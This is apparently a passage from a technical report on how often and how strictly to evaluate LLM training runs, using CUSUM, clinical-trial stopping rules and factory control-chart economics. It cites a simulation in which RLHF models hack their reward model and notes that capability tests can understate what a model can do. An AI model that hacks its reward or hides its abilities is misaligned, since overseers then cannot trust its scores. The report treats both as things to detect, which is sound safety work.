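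Shiryaev's rule can also account for planned changes. If the team switches to a new dataset and estimates a 10 per cent chance that the switch introduces a fault, it sets q to 0.1 for that one step. The rule's weakness is that q and L are both guesses when the fault is one nobody has seen before.

The team can also use the probability to decide when to test next. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a rule that skips observations while p is below a lower threshold and raises an alarm when p reaches an upper one. With normally distributed noise and moderate false-alarm probabilities, the rule used less than half the observations before the change and was at most 10 per cent slower to detect it. In the example, after the 39 per cent at test 6, the team would test the next saved checkpoint within hours instead of waiting until the next day.

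### Two thousand chances of a false alarm

At the interval of 0.87 days, the reference run has about 104 evaluations. If each one covers 20 metrics, the team makes 2,080 comparisons. At the conventional 5 per cent level, one healthy score in 20 sets off an alarm, so a healthy run would produce about 104 false alarms, an average of one per evaluation.

Reducing false alarms to an average of one per run requires a threshold of about 3.3 standard deviations, which a healthy score crosses once in 2,080 tests. If the tests are independent, 63 per cent of healthy runs will still have at least one false alarm, and reducing that share to 5 per cent requires a threshold of about 4.1 standard deviations. If the metrics are correlated, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but they are concentrated in fewer runs, some of which have several.

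A stricter alarm threshold makes a single score much less likely to detect a real drop. A single test at the 5 per cent level detects a drop of three standard deviations 91 per cent of the time. That falls to 38 per cent with a threshold of 3.3 standard deviations, and to 14 per cent with a threshold of 4.1.

Tracking 20 metrics instead of one delays detection much less with CUSUM than with a single-score limit. With a CUSUM threshold of 5 on each of the 20 metrics, a healthy run would have 2.2 false alarms on average. Raising the threshold to 5.8 reduces this to one and delays the detection of a 1.5-standard-deviation drop by less than one test. A single-score limit with the same false-alarm rate would need 28 tests to detect that drop, compared with 17 when the team tracked one metric.

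### How clinical trials handle repeated looks

Medical researchers also check accumulating data several times and may stop a trial early. If they test at the 5 per cent level at each of five looks, the chance of declaring that a useless treatment works rises to about 14 per cent. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three established sets of limits that keep this overall chance at about 5 per cent. The table converts these limits into standard errors.

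| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.96 | 2.04 |

Pocock's limit is constant, while O'Brien and Fleming's is proportional to 1/√I, where I is the amount of information collected so far. This makes O'Brien and Fleming's limit very strict early on and close to the ordinary limit at the end.

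These schemes fix the number of looks in advance. Lan and DeMets removed that restriction by treating the permitted error as a budget to spend over the trial. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* gives the two usual spending functions, where t is the fraction of the data collected and α the total error:

Pocock type: α ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(z_α/2 / √t)

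Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_α/2 is 1.96 when α is 5 per cent. Halfway through such a trial, the first function has spent 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the second only 0.6.

Training teams could borrow the error budget, which would let them add an unplanned test without losing track of the overall false-alarm rate. They could also set different limits for different risks. The protocol *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, which covers chloroquine and other drugs, sets limits for harm of about 2.37 at each of three interim looks, and limits for benefit of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36. The harm limits allowed the researchers to stop giving patients a drug without definitive proof that it was harmful.

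The limits themselves work poorly for detecting faults. A trial tests for a treatment effect that is present from the start, so all the data are relevant. A training fault begins partway through, and averaging the scores that follow with earlier healthy ones dilutes its effect. Suppose a fault lowers scores by 1.5 standard deviations after test 80. Ten tests later, the average of all 90 scores is only 1.6 standard errors low, which is inside every limit in the table. CUSUM would typically have raised an alarm six tests after the fault began.

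The O'Brien–Fleming limits are also hardest to cross early on, when a training fault wastes the most compute. And clinical trials involve far fewer checks than training runs. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* found that 75 per cent of the trials it reviewed planned only one or two interim analyses.

Clinical trial methods are better suited to deciding whether a healthy but disappointing run is worth finishing. Trials often stop for futility when the estimated chance of ending with a significant result falls below 10 to 20 per cent. Ciolino and colleagues cite a study of intensive glucose control after a stroke, which stopped after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. A developer could similarly estimate the chance that a run will beat its predecessor by the last day, and stop if that chance is too low to justify the remaining cost.

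### EvalStop: stopping after two declines

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler alarm rule on a simulated computing cluster. When a job's score falls at two evaluations in a row, the rule stops the job, frees its GPUs and keeps the best checkpoint.

The main simulation, repeated with five random seeds, had 200 jobs from five customers sharing 64 GPUs. Eighty per cent of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to the scores of a second model trained on human preferences. In 60 per cent of those, the model eventually hacked the reward. Its evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through the job and then declined, while the training loss kept falling towards a plateau. In the other 40 per cent, the evaluation score kept rising, with some noise. Evaluations came after every 15 per cent of a job,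 and the simulator gave the stopping rules no direct indication of which jobs were hacking.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rule with two alternatives. One stopped every reinforcement-learning job at a fixed point, and the other stopped a job when its loss improved by less than 2 per cent over three checkpoints. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were hacking, and recall is the share of hacking jobs that the rule stopped.

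| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Stop at 50% of the job | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| Stop at 65% of the job | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

The fixed-time rules save the most compute because they also stop every healthy reinforcement-learning job. Their false-positive rate is below 100 per cent, apparently because the denominator includes other kinds of job, which these rules never stop. If the denominator included only healthy reinforcement-learning jobs, the two-decline rule's rate would be about 2.3 per cent instead of 1.5. The loss-plateau rule did badly because the loss levels off at about the same point whether or not the model is hacking.

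Adding the two-decline rule to the scheduler reduced average job completion time by 9.4 per cent and cut the share of compute wasted after a job's peak from 34.5 to 26.9 per cent. The rule also improved completion times under three other schedulers, by 6.5 to 25 per cent. Merely giving declining jobs a lower priority left them in the queue, and the average completion time more than doubled.

A recall of 99 per cent does not mean early detection. With evaluations 15 per cent apart, two declines can take almost a third of the job, so the rule saved only about a tenth of the planned compute. The number of declines it requires matters a great deal:

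| Consecutive declines required | Jobs stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 127 |
| 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 57 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 |

Stopping a job after a single decline led to 127 stops. About 92 jobs were hacking, so at least 35 of those stops were mistakes. A rule requiring four declines stopped almost no jobs, because few had that many evaluations left after the peak.

The rule saved more compute when evaluations were more frequent: 24 per cent of the planned total with an evaluation every 5 per cent of a job, 15 per cent with one every 10 per cent, 4.8 per cent with one every 20 per cent, and under 1 per cent with one every 30 per cent. The study does not report precision for each interval. Some of the 24 per cent may come from stopping healthy jobs, because scores change less between closely spaced evaluations and noise can more easily produce two declines.

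The study did measure precision as the noise increased:

| Standard deviation of score noise | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 points | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 points | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 8 points | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 12 points | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. It was 89 per cent when a fifth of the reinforcement-learning jobs involved hacking and 99 per cent when four fifths did.

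All of these jobs followed synthetic curves with a clean peak or a steady rise, and the noise was independent from one evaluation to the next. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying real training traces. The simulator counted one to five minutes of GPU time for each evaluation, but the researchers did not look for the best evaluation schedule.

Stopping after two declines in a row would work badly on the reference run. If a model's ability is not changing and the noise is independent, three successive scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, and one of those orders is two declines in a row. The rule would stop a healthy run on a plateau after about eight tests on average, however small the noise. CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would stop it after about 930 tests on average. Counting declines suits short jobs with a few widely spaced tests, where healthy scores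 clearly rise from one test to the next.

### CUSUM on real training runs

CUSUM's guarantees depend on knowing what healthy scores look like, which is often hard. Wang (2026) tested CUSUM on a 0.6-billion-parameter language model in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*. For each of three random seeds, Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps, then branched the run into a healthy continuation and three damaged ones. One damaged run used a learning rate 15 times too high, one repeated the same eight training examples, and one switched to mathematics problems at a high learning rate.

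The monitor checked five statistics of the model's internal activity every 10 steps for both rises and falls. Wang set the thresholds for each seed using only the healthy branches of the other two seeds. The monitor detected all nine damaged branches within 60 steps, but it also raised a false alarm on every healthy branch. A simple limit on held-out loss, set three standard deviations above normal, detected all nine within 30 steps with no false alarms. The monitor was faster than this limit in only one case, by one measurement.

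The false alarms arose because healthy runs differed from each other more than each one varied over time. One of the statistics had averages of 814.2, 812.9 and 813.1 in the three healthy runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Measuring the change since the branching point removed one of the three false alarms. Two calibration runs were also far too few. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate to 5 per cent across ten tests requires a rate of 0.5 per cent for each test, but two runs can only give a measured rate of 0, 50 or 100 per cent. In a simulation with 12 independent signals, thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series gave at least one on 98.5 per cent of new series.

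The damage in this experiment was large enough to show in the loss, which favoured the simpler monitor. For a fault that leaves the loss unchanged, a developer needs another signal, and CUSUM can't make up for a poor one. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) applied CUSUM and two similar methods to encoders that learn without labels. In the runs with a decline, the training loss improved while the encoder got worse. Even the best combinations of method and signal, chosen in hindsight, caught only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

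Failures also tend to be predictable from training logs only shortly before they happen. Zhao and colleagues found that when 2 per cent of the training budget remained before the failure, the strongest language models ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about 75 per cent of the time. With 10 per cent remaining, this fell to between 61 and 67 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

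### Slow drift and correlated scores

CUSUM can raise far more false alarms if the expected score is wrong. If a healthy run's true level is half a standard deviation below what the team expects, CUSUM will raise a false alarm every 38 tests on average, instead of every 930. An average of ten baseline scores has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so errors approaching half a standard deviation are common.

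The expected score also rises as the model learns, so a team does better to set its level from an early healthy stretch of the same run and its rate of improvement from previous runs. Comparing each score with the starting level could miss a model that has stopped learning, since its score might still be well above that level. Updating the expected score from recent results can hide a slow fault. Suppose a fault lowers the score by 0.1 points a day, and each day's expected score is the average of the previous seven days' scores. That average is only 0.4 points above the current score, less than the allowance of 0.5, so CUSUM may never accumulate enough evidence for an alarm.

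Slow faults take a long time to detect, even with a good baseline. In the earlier example, if the model should be gaining 0.1 points a day but stops learning, the alarm goes off after about 15 daily tests, and those days cost $7.2 million.

Correlation between successive scores causes further false alarms, because low scores then come in clusters that look like a fault. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring scores would cut the time between CUSUM's false alarms from 930 tests to a few dozen. Raising the threshold enough to restore the original rate would increase the time needed to detect a drop of 1.5 standard deviations from about six tests to about 14.

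*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each score depends on earlier ones. A team can predict each score from the previous one and run CUSUM on the differences between the predicted and actual scores. This corrects the false-alarm rate, but correlated scores still carry less information than independent ones. The safest way to set the threshold is to replay the rule on whole healthy runs, or on long unbroken sections of them, so that the correlations stay in the data.

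### Investigating before halting

A team can use a fairly sensitive first alarm and confirm it with a second test before stopping the run. If each of the 2,080 comparisons has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a healthy run has about 21 first alarms. After each one, the team tests the same metric on the next saved checkpoint, at the 5 per cent level. If the noise in the two tests is independent, only about one false alarm per run survives, the same as with a single limit of 3.3 standard deviations. But the two-step check detects 68 per cent of drops of three standard deviations, compared with 38 per cent for the single limit. Even if every repeat cost as much as a full $4,000 pass, all 21 would cost $84,000, or 0.2 per cent of the training budget.

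The second test should use a different checkpoint, in case the first one was unusually weak, as in the K2 Team's smaller run. New test items also help, in case the first set produced a low score by chance. If the second score is also bad, engineers can read the model's answers, check recent changes to the code and data, and test earlier checkpoints to find when the problem began.

Whether training should continue in the meantime depends on the probability of a fault. The team wastes $20,000 for each hour it trains a faulty run or pauses a healthy one. If wasted compute is the only concern, it should therefore pause when a fault is more likely than not. In the ten-score example, that happens at test 8, when Shiryaev's probability rises from 39 to 79 per cent. The team should pause at a lower probability if the fault could also do harm while training continues.

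In clinical trials, an independent monitoring board does the investigating. Ciolino and colleagues recommend setting the stopping rules in advance but generally not making them binding, so the board can weigh the results alongside everything else it knows about the trial. Similarly, in a training run, the second test should start automatically, and a named person should decide whether to halt. That person should have to record a reason for overriding a confirmed alarm, because frequent overrides can make testing worse than not testing at all.

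After a rollback or a change of data, the old expected scores may no longer apply. The team should reset CUSUM to zero and estimate a new baseline, but the monitor is then least reliable just after the change, which may itself have introduced a fault. If the team also tests the checkpoint from just before the change on the same items, it has a comparison for the new scores from the first day.

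## Setting frequency, size and alarm level together: how much compute to spend

So far, we have made each choice with most of the others held fixed, but the choices affect each other. A stricter alarm limit misses more faults, which is a reason to test more often. But testing more often raises more false alarms, which is a reason for a stricter limit or a larger test. Factory statisticians worked on this joint problem in the 1950s, and their solution needs only small changes to fit a training run.

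### Duncan's economic design of control charts

Monitoring a production line with a control chart requires deciding how many items to measure, how often, and how far a result may stray before someone looks for a cause. Weiler (1952), in *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean*, compared small, frequent samples with larger, rarer ones and derived the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection. Duncan (1956), in *The Economic Design of X̄ Charts*, chose the sample size, sampling interval and alarm limit together to maximise the factory's average net income.

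Singh and Khanday, in *Economic Design of X̅ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*, restate the model. If λ is the fault rate, L the loss per hour of faulty production, α the chance of a false alarm per sample and h the interval, the average cost per hour is

(λLB + αF/h + λW)/(1 + λB) + (b + sn)/h.

Here B is the average time from the start of a fault until someone finds its cause, F is the cost of a false alarm, and W is the cost of tracking down a real fault. Each sample costs a fixed b plus s for each of its n items. Duncan assumed that production continues during the search and left out repair costs, which make little difference to the best design because a fault needs repairing no matter when someone finds it.

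*Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts* (Murthy and Rambabu, 1997) applied a version of the model to two iron foundries and compared the best design with a conventional one that samples 30 castings an hour and sets the limit at three standard deviations.

| Product | Conventional design, cost per hour | Best design | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates for telephone poles | 204 rupees | 28 castings every 80 minutes, limit 2.14 | 175 rupees |
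| Cylinder liners | 119 rupees | 32 castings every 23 minutes, limit 2.41 | 79 rupees |

Both foundries did better with a lower alarm limit, but one needed to sample less often and the other more often. The savings are model estimates based partly on assumed inputs, not measured results.

An example from a Portuguese pulp mill shows why sampling frequency, sample size and alarm limit should be chosen together. Zempléni, Véber and colleagues (2004) calculated in *Control charts* that the mill's checks on pulp brightness cost 93.1 euros an hour, including losses from missed faults. Keeping the mill's sample size of five specimens and choosing the best interval and limit would have lowered the cost only to 89.9 euros. Measuring one specimen at a time, two and a half times as often, lowered it to 56.8 euros.

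Few factories seem to have used such calculations. *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997) states that no analytical approach to economic chart design had become widely used. Ho (2023) writes in lecture notes for the University of São Paulo that practitioners still choose the interval arbitrarily.

### The formula for a training run

A perfect test finds a fault at the next look, on average h/2 after it starts. If each look finds the fault only with probability β, it takes 1/β looks on average, and every look after the first adds a full interval. The mean delay is therefore

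h/2 + (1/β − 1)h = h(1/β − 1/2).

A look costs c in compute and, in a healthy run, raises a false alarm with probability α. If each false alarm costs F, a look really costs c + αF. The total cost per day is

(c + αF)/h + λLh(1/β − 1/2),

and it is lowest at

h = √[(c + αF) / (λL(1/β − 1/2))],

where it equals 2√[λL(c + αF)(1/β − 1/2)]. With β = 1 and no false alarms, this is the square-root rule for a perfect test. Singh and Khanday reach the same expression for the interval by simplifying Duncan's model for rare faults.

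Only the product (c + αF)(1/β − 1/2) depends on the design of the test. A developer can therefore choose the number of items and the alarm limit that minimize this product, and then calculate the interval. The fault rate and the daily loss affect only the interval. Murthy and Rambabu found the same in their foundry example, where a higher fault rate shortened the best interval but left the sample size and limit unchanged. Goel, Jain and Wu (1968), in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, split the problem similarly, using an explicit equation for the interval and a harder one for the sample size and limit.

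The formula assumes that faults occur at a constant rate and persist until someone repairs them, that the run then returns to a checkpoint from just before the fault, and that the run is endless. Deeb and Hryniewicz (2008), in *An approximate economically optimal inspection interval for production processes*, derive a correction for short runs. When false alarms are rare, it multiplies the interval by about √(r/(1 + r)), where r is the expected number of faults per run. For the reference run, with r = 2, the interval for a perfect test would shrink from 21 hours to 17. The correction is doubtful for so few faults, because their model counts a full average fault-free period, here 45 days, after every repair, even if the run ends sooner. However, choosing the wrong one of these two intervals adds only 2 per cent to the cost.

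### Why repeated tests may not help

The most important assumption is that looks are independent, so that a fault missed today has the same chance of being found tomorrow. With a power of 0.5, five independent looks miss only 3 per cent of faults. But a test that always found half of all faults and never found the other half would also have an average power of 0.5. Five looks would then miss 50 per cent of faults, and more looks would not reduce that share.

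Suppose one of the reference run's two expected faults is of a kind the standard pass cannot detect. Such faults would waste an expected $15.9 million, however often the team ran the pass. A different suite that always revealed them would be worth running every six days, even at $100,000 each time. Testing for these faults and detecting them late would then cost about $2.9 million in total.

Using the average power understates the delay in less extreme cases too. If a test has 90 per cent power against half of all faults and 10 per cent against the rest, its average power is 50 per cent. The average of 1/β − 1/2 is 5.1, whereas a power of 50 per cent against every fault would give 1.5, so the mean delay is 3.4 times the figure calculated from the average power. The best interval falls from 12 hours to 6.5. A developer should therefore average the expected delays across kinds of fault rather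 than the powers.

Industrial statisticians disagree about how much such differences matter. Murthy and Rambabu report that several earlier researchers, including Duncan, found that a model with one average fault closely approximated a model with many. Shiravani, Bameni Moghadam and Pourtaheri (2025), in *Realistic economic design of Shewhart control charts*, object to another common simplification, that no second fault starts before someone finds the first. They found that an earlier model that relied on it substantially underestimated costs. For the reference run, this simplification is mostly harmless because the chance of a second fault during an 18-hour delay is below 2 per cent, but it fails if the tests cannot detect the first fault.

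Developers can check whether repeated tests miss faults independently by planting faults in small runs and testing several successive checkpoints. If the later tests find few of the faults that the first one missed, the team needs a different test, because running the same one more often will not help.

### How much of the budget should go to testing?

If false alarms cost nothing, the best evaluation share is

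c/(hL) = √[cλ(1/β − 1/2)/L].

The table applies this to the illustrative reference run.

| Test and fault rate | Cost of a look | Power | Best interval | Evaluation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | $4,000 | 1 | 21 hours | 0.96% |
| Weaker test | $4,000 | 0.5 | 12 hours | 1.67% |
| Twice the cost, more power | $8,000 | 0.8 | 24 hours | 1.67% |
| Perfect test, a tenth of the fault rate | $4,000 | 1 | 2.7 days | 0.30% |
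| Perfect but expensive suite | $100,000 | 1 | 4.3 days | 4.8% |
| Weak and expensive suite | $100,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 days | 8.3% |

In each case, late detection costs as much again as the tests.

Doubling the cost of a look to raise its power from 0.5 to 0.8 exactly breaks even. The product c(1/β − 1/2) is $4,000 × 1.5 for the weaker test and $8,000 × 0.75 for the stronger one, and both come to $6,000. If the stronger test cost less than $8,000, it would be the better choice. Raising power from 0.5 to 1 would justify up to three times the cost. The stronger test also gives the team half as many results to read, an advantage the formula leaves out.

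The optimal compute budget for monitoring rises with the square root of the compute each test uses. If a larger evaluation suite uses 25 times as much compute per test as the standard one, the budget should be five times as large and the tests a fifth as frequent. Testing at the old interval would use far too much compute, and keeping the old budget would make the tests too infrequent.

Evaluation can take a smaller share of the compute in a larger run. If the daily cost of training quadruples while each look still costs $4,000, the best interval between looks and the share spent on evaluation both halve. In practice, each look would also cost more, because a larger model uses more compute to answer each item. If the cost of a look rose in proportion to the cost of training, the share would stay the same.

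### When false alarms cost more than the tests

Each test is another chance for a false alarm. In Ho's example, a chart with limits at three standard deviations averages one false alarm every 370 hours with hourly samples and one every 185 hours with half-hourly samples.

Suppose the reference run's test is perfect except that it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of looks, and each false alarm leads to a $1 million investigation. False alarms then cost $10,000 per look on average, two and a half times as much as the evaluation itself. If the team ignores this cost and keeps testing every 21 hours, it can expect about one false alarm during the run.

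| Interval | Evaluation | False alarms | Late detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hours | $416,000 | $1,039,000 | $416,000 | $1.87 million |
| 39 hours | $222,000 | $556,000 | $778,000 | $1.56 million |

The formula gives the longer interval, which lowers the evaluation share to 0.51 per cent, so a low share can be a sensible response to costly alarms. But the team would gain more by making alarms less costly. If it could dismiss most false alarms after a few more tests, so that the average one cost $100,000, the best interval would be 23 hours and the total would fall to $0.93 million. That would save over $600,000, which is more than the evaluations cost at either interval in the table.

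### Choosing the items and the alarm limit

For a given benchmark, the probabilities α and β depend on the number of items and the alarm limit. Suppose a fault lowers the score by 3 points and an alarm sounds whenever a single score falls below the limit. The noise is the same as in the earlier comparison of small and large tests: results on 10 per cent of the items differ between checkpoints, and the model's ability fluctuates by 0.8 points. A pass costs $1,200 plus $1.40 per item, and a false alarm costs $1 million.

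The table gives the total cost of tests, false alarms and late detection over the run, in millions of dollars. Each figure uses the best interval for that design.

| Items | Limit of 2 standard deviations | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.03 | 2.24 | 1.96 | 2.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.87 |
| 2,000 | 2.42 | 1.71 | **1.52** | 1.78 |
| 4,000 | 2.44 | 1.79 | 1.68 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2.70 | 2.20 | 2.23 | 2.67 |

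The best design here runs a 2,000-item test every 15 hours, with an alarm limit of three standard deviations. Each test has only a 57 per cent chance of finding the fault. The evaluations cost $568,000, or 1.3 per cent of the training budget, false alarms cost $192,000, and late detection costs $760,000. Lowering the limit to two standard deviations would raise the chance of finding the fault to 88 per cent per test, but it would cause so many false alarms that the team should test only every two days, and the total cost would be 60 per cent higher.

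In the table, the total stays within about 30 per cent of its lowest figure with between 1,000 and 4,000 items and a limit between 2.5 and 3.5. The best limit depends on the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $100,000 instead of $1 million, the best limit for 2,000 items falls from about 3 to about 2.3.

Factories can detect smaller changes by measuring more items, which averages out the noise. In an example from Singh and Khanday, with the limit at three standard deviations, the best sample size is 23 items for a change of one standard deviation and 88 for a change of half that. In training, a larger evaluation doesn't remove the fluctuation between checkpoints, so a drop of 1.5 points can never exceed 1.9 standard deviations in one test. To detect a drop that small, the team has to combine scores from several checkpoints.

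The same formula works for CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from successive scores, if 1/β becomes the average number of tests the rule needs to detect the fault and α becomes one divided by the average number of tests between false alarms. In the earlier comparison, CUSUM took an average of 5.8 tests to detect a drop of 1.5 standard deviations, and a limit on single scores took 17, both with one false alarm per 930 tests. If each pass costs $4,000 and each false alarm costs $1 million, the best CUSUM design costs $3.0 million over the run, and the best single-score design with that false-alarm rate costs $5.4 million. Zempléni and colleagues found that CUSUM saved 5 to 25 per cent in their factory model, with larger savings when shifts were rare and false alarms were expensive.

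The CUSUM design would test every seven hours and have an evaluation share of 2.8 per cent. But scores taken that close together may be correlated, which would reduce the gain.

### Testing again after a suspicious score

With a fixed interval, the team tests on the same schedule whatever the last result was. It can wait longer after a good score, and should test again soon after a doubtful one.

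Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, derive the rule mentioned earlier. It skips tests while the probability of a fault, p, is below a lower threshold B and raises an alarm when p passes an upper threshold A. They aim to minimise the average detection delay while limiting the probability of a false alarm and the average number of observations taken before the fault. Between observations, the monitor raises p only to account for the chance that a new fault has started. Unless the limit on observations is severe, a developer can set A from the tolerable false-alarm rate and B from the testing budget, without adjusting one for the other.

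For the reference run, suppose B is 2 per cent and the team wants to detect a fault that lowers scores by 1.5 standard deviations. The team tests when p reaches 2 per cent. If the score is exactly as expected, p falls to 0.7 per cent and takes about 15 hours to return to 2 per cent. If the score is one standard deviation better than expected, p falls to 0.15 per cent and the team can wait 20 hours before the next test. If it is one standard deviation worse, p rises to 2.9 per cent and the team should test the next saved checkpoint.

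In simulations with a drop of one standard deviation, Banerjee and Veeravalli's rule used up to 25 per cent fewer observations before the fault with almost no extra delay, and up to 70 per cent fewer with 10 per cent more delay. It did better than skipping observations at random, especially when faults were rare. Very severe limits on observations worked badly. In one case, observing at only 7.5 per cent of the time steps before the fault gave an average delay of 30 steps, compared with about 13 when observing at every step.

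These savings are relative to observing at every opportunity. A team that saves a checkpoint every two hours and tests one every 21 hours already skips about nine in ten, so it can't expect to cut its remaining tests by another 70 per cent.

Confirming a sensitive first alarm with a second test, as described earlier, still helps. The best design in the table uses 2,000 items to detect a fault that lowers the score by 3 points. Its first limit can be lowered to two standard deviations below the expected score if an alarm also requires the next saved checkpoint to score more than 1.64 standard deviations below it. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the combined check finds 83 per cent of such faults and raises a false alarm on 0.11 per cent of looks.

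| | One test, limit of 3 | Lower limit with a repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interval | 15 hours | 20 hours |
| Evaluation compute | $568,000 | $443,000 |
| False alarms | $192,000 | $123,000 |
| Late detection | $760,000 | $647,000 |
| Total | $1.52 million | $1.21 million |

The late-detection figure includes two extra hours per fault spent waiting for the repeat test. The repeats add very little compute, because a healthy run needs only two or three. Responding to results therefore reduces both evaluation compute and detection delay.

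Factories have also adjusted the alarm limit during production. *An economic Shewhart control chart adjustment strategy for the twenty-first century* (Zou, 2000) describes a chart whose limit becomes tighter after a set number of samples, which saved $44 an hour in one example. Zou's model assumes that a shift becomes more likely the longer the process has run without one, and even then a constant limit was sometimes best. If faults in a training run arrive at a constant rate, the team has no such reason to tighten its limit over time. Faults are more likely just after a change of data or software, though, so there is reason to tighten the limit then.

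### Which inputs matter most

The lowest achievable cost rises with the square root of the fault rate, the daily loss and the full cost of a look. In the factory model of Zempléni and colleagues, cutting the fault rate to a quarter similarly cut the cost by about half. For planning, the extra cost of a wrong guess matters more, and the table shows it for the reference run. Except where noted, the table assumes a perfect test that raises no false alarms.

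| What the plan assumes | What is true | Planned interval | Best interval | Extra cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A look costs $4,000 | $8,000 | 21 hours | 29 hours | 6% |
| Power of 0.9 | 0.5 | 19 hours | 12 hours | 10% |
| No false alarms | 1% per look, $1 million each | 21 hours | 39 hours | 20% |
| 2 faults per run | 8 | 21 hours | 10 hours | 25% |
| A fault wastes all later training | It wastes a quarter of its value | 21 hours | 42 hours | 25% |
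| Power of 0.9 | 0.1 | 19 hours | 5 hours | 110% |

The last column compares the planned interval with the best one under the true conditions. Most errors by a factor of two to four add at most a quarter to the cost. Murthy and Rambabu likewise found that their design was relatively insensitive to errors in the cost estimates. Errors in power are the main exception, because power can be close to zero, and no interval can make up for a test that never detects the fault.

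The reference run deliberately assumes a high daily loss of $480,000. If a fault only slows learning by a quarter, each day of delay wastes $120,000 instead, and the best evaluation share halves. A fault that could cause harm after release raises both the daily loss and the best evaluation share.

### Estimating the inputs from past runs

The GPU time each evaluation takes up is the easiest input to measure, because scheduler logs show how many GPU-hours it reserved, including idle time. To estimate the compute lost to a false alarm, the team can record how long the cluster waited during each investigation and how much training it had to repeat. The team should average over all false alarms, because most may take an hour to dismiss while a few lead to a rollback.

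The team can estimate the false-alarm rate by replaying the alarm rule on scores from healthy runs, but confirming a low rate takes a lot of data. If the rule raises no alarms in 100 healthy looks, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. It takes about 300 looks without an alarm, or three reference runs, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, false alarms at $1 million each would cost more than the tests.

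To estimate the fault rate, a developer divides the number of faults by the days of training observed. The count should include faults that engineers discovered by accident or after the run had finished, since the tests may have missed them. A small count can be enough. If a developer has recorded four faults, the true expected number over the same period could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2, but a schedule based on four would cost at most 22 per cent more than the best schedule for any number in that range.

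The estimate is less certain when the team has to infer the faults from noisy scores. Zempléni and colleagues simulated a process that shifted once every ten observations on average, and estimated the shift rate from the data alone. The standard deviation of the estimate was 44 per cent of the true rate with 100 observations and 20 per cent with 500.

A team can also revise its estimate of the fault rate during a run. *Determining the most appropriate sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes changing the interval whenever the rate of disturbances appears to have changed. For example, a developer might see two faults in a 90-day run and then three in the first 20 days of the next. Pooling the data gives five faults in 110 days, or about four per 90-day run, which shortens the best interval for a perfect test from 21 hours to about 14.5. If the three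 new faults shared a cause that engineers have since removed, the old rate may still be the better estimate.

Power is the hardest input to estimate. Planting faults in small runs gives a usable first estimate. If a test finds 10 of 20 planted faults, its true power against faults of that kind is probably between 27 and 73 per cent, and planning for 50 per cent adds at most 7 per cent to the compute used. Planted faults include only the kinds that somebody thought of, so a team can also run its current tests on stored checkpoints from just before and just after each real fault in its past runs, to see which tests would have caught it. Keeping those few pairs of checkpoints takes little storage.

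## Tests for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour during training

In most of the calculations so far, a missed fault could waste at most the cost of the run. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon, or that breaks into other people's computers, can do harm without that limit, and returning to an earlier checkpoint does not undo the harm.

The square-root rule still holds if L stands for the expected harm for each day the danger goes unnoticed, but reasonable estimates of L can differ by a factor of a hundred. Suppose a suite of dangerous-capability tests costs $100,000, and the model in the reference run has a one-in-ten chance of becoming dangerous during the 90 days. If the expected harm is $10 million a day, the best interval between tests is 4.2 days, and the tests cost $2.1 million in total, or 5 per cent of the training cost. If it is $1 billion a day, the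 best interval is 10 hours, and the tests cost half as much as the training.

Developers have therefore mostly relied on thresholds. They name a dangerous ability, set a warning score below the dangerous level, and act when a model reaches that score. The warning has to come early partly because a test shows only the least that a model can do. A model that fails a task may still have the ability, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, allowed too few attempts or left out a useful tool. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it often falls short. In an October 2024 self-review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability (Anthropic, 2026).

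### How large the safety margin should be

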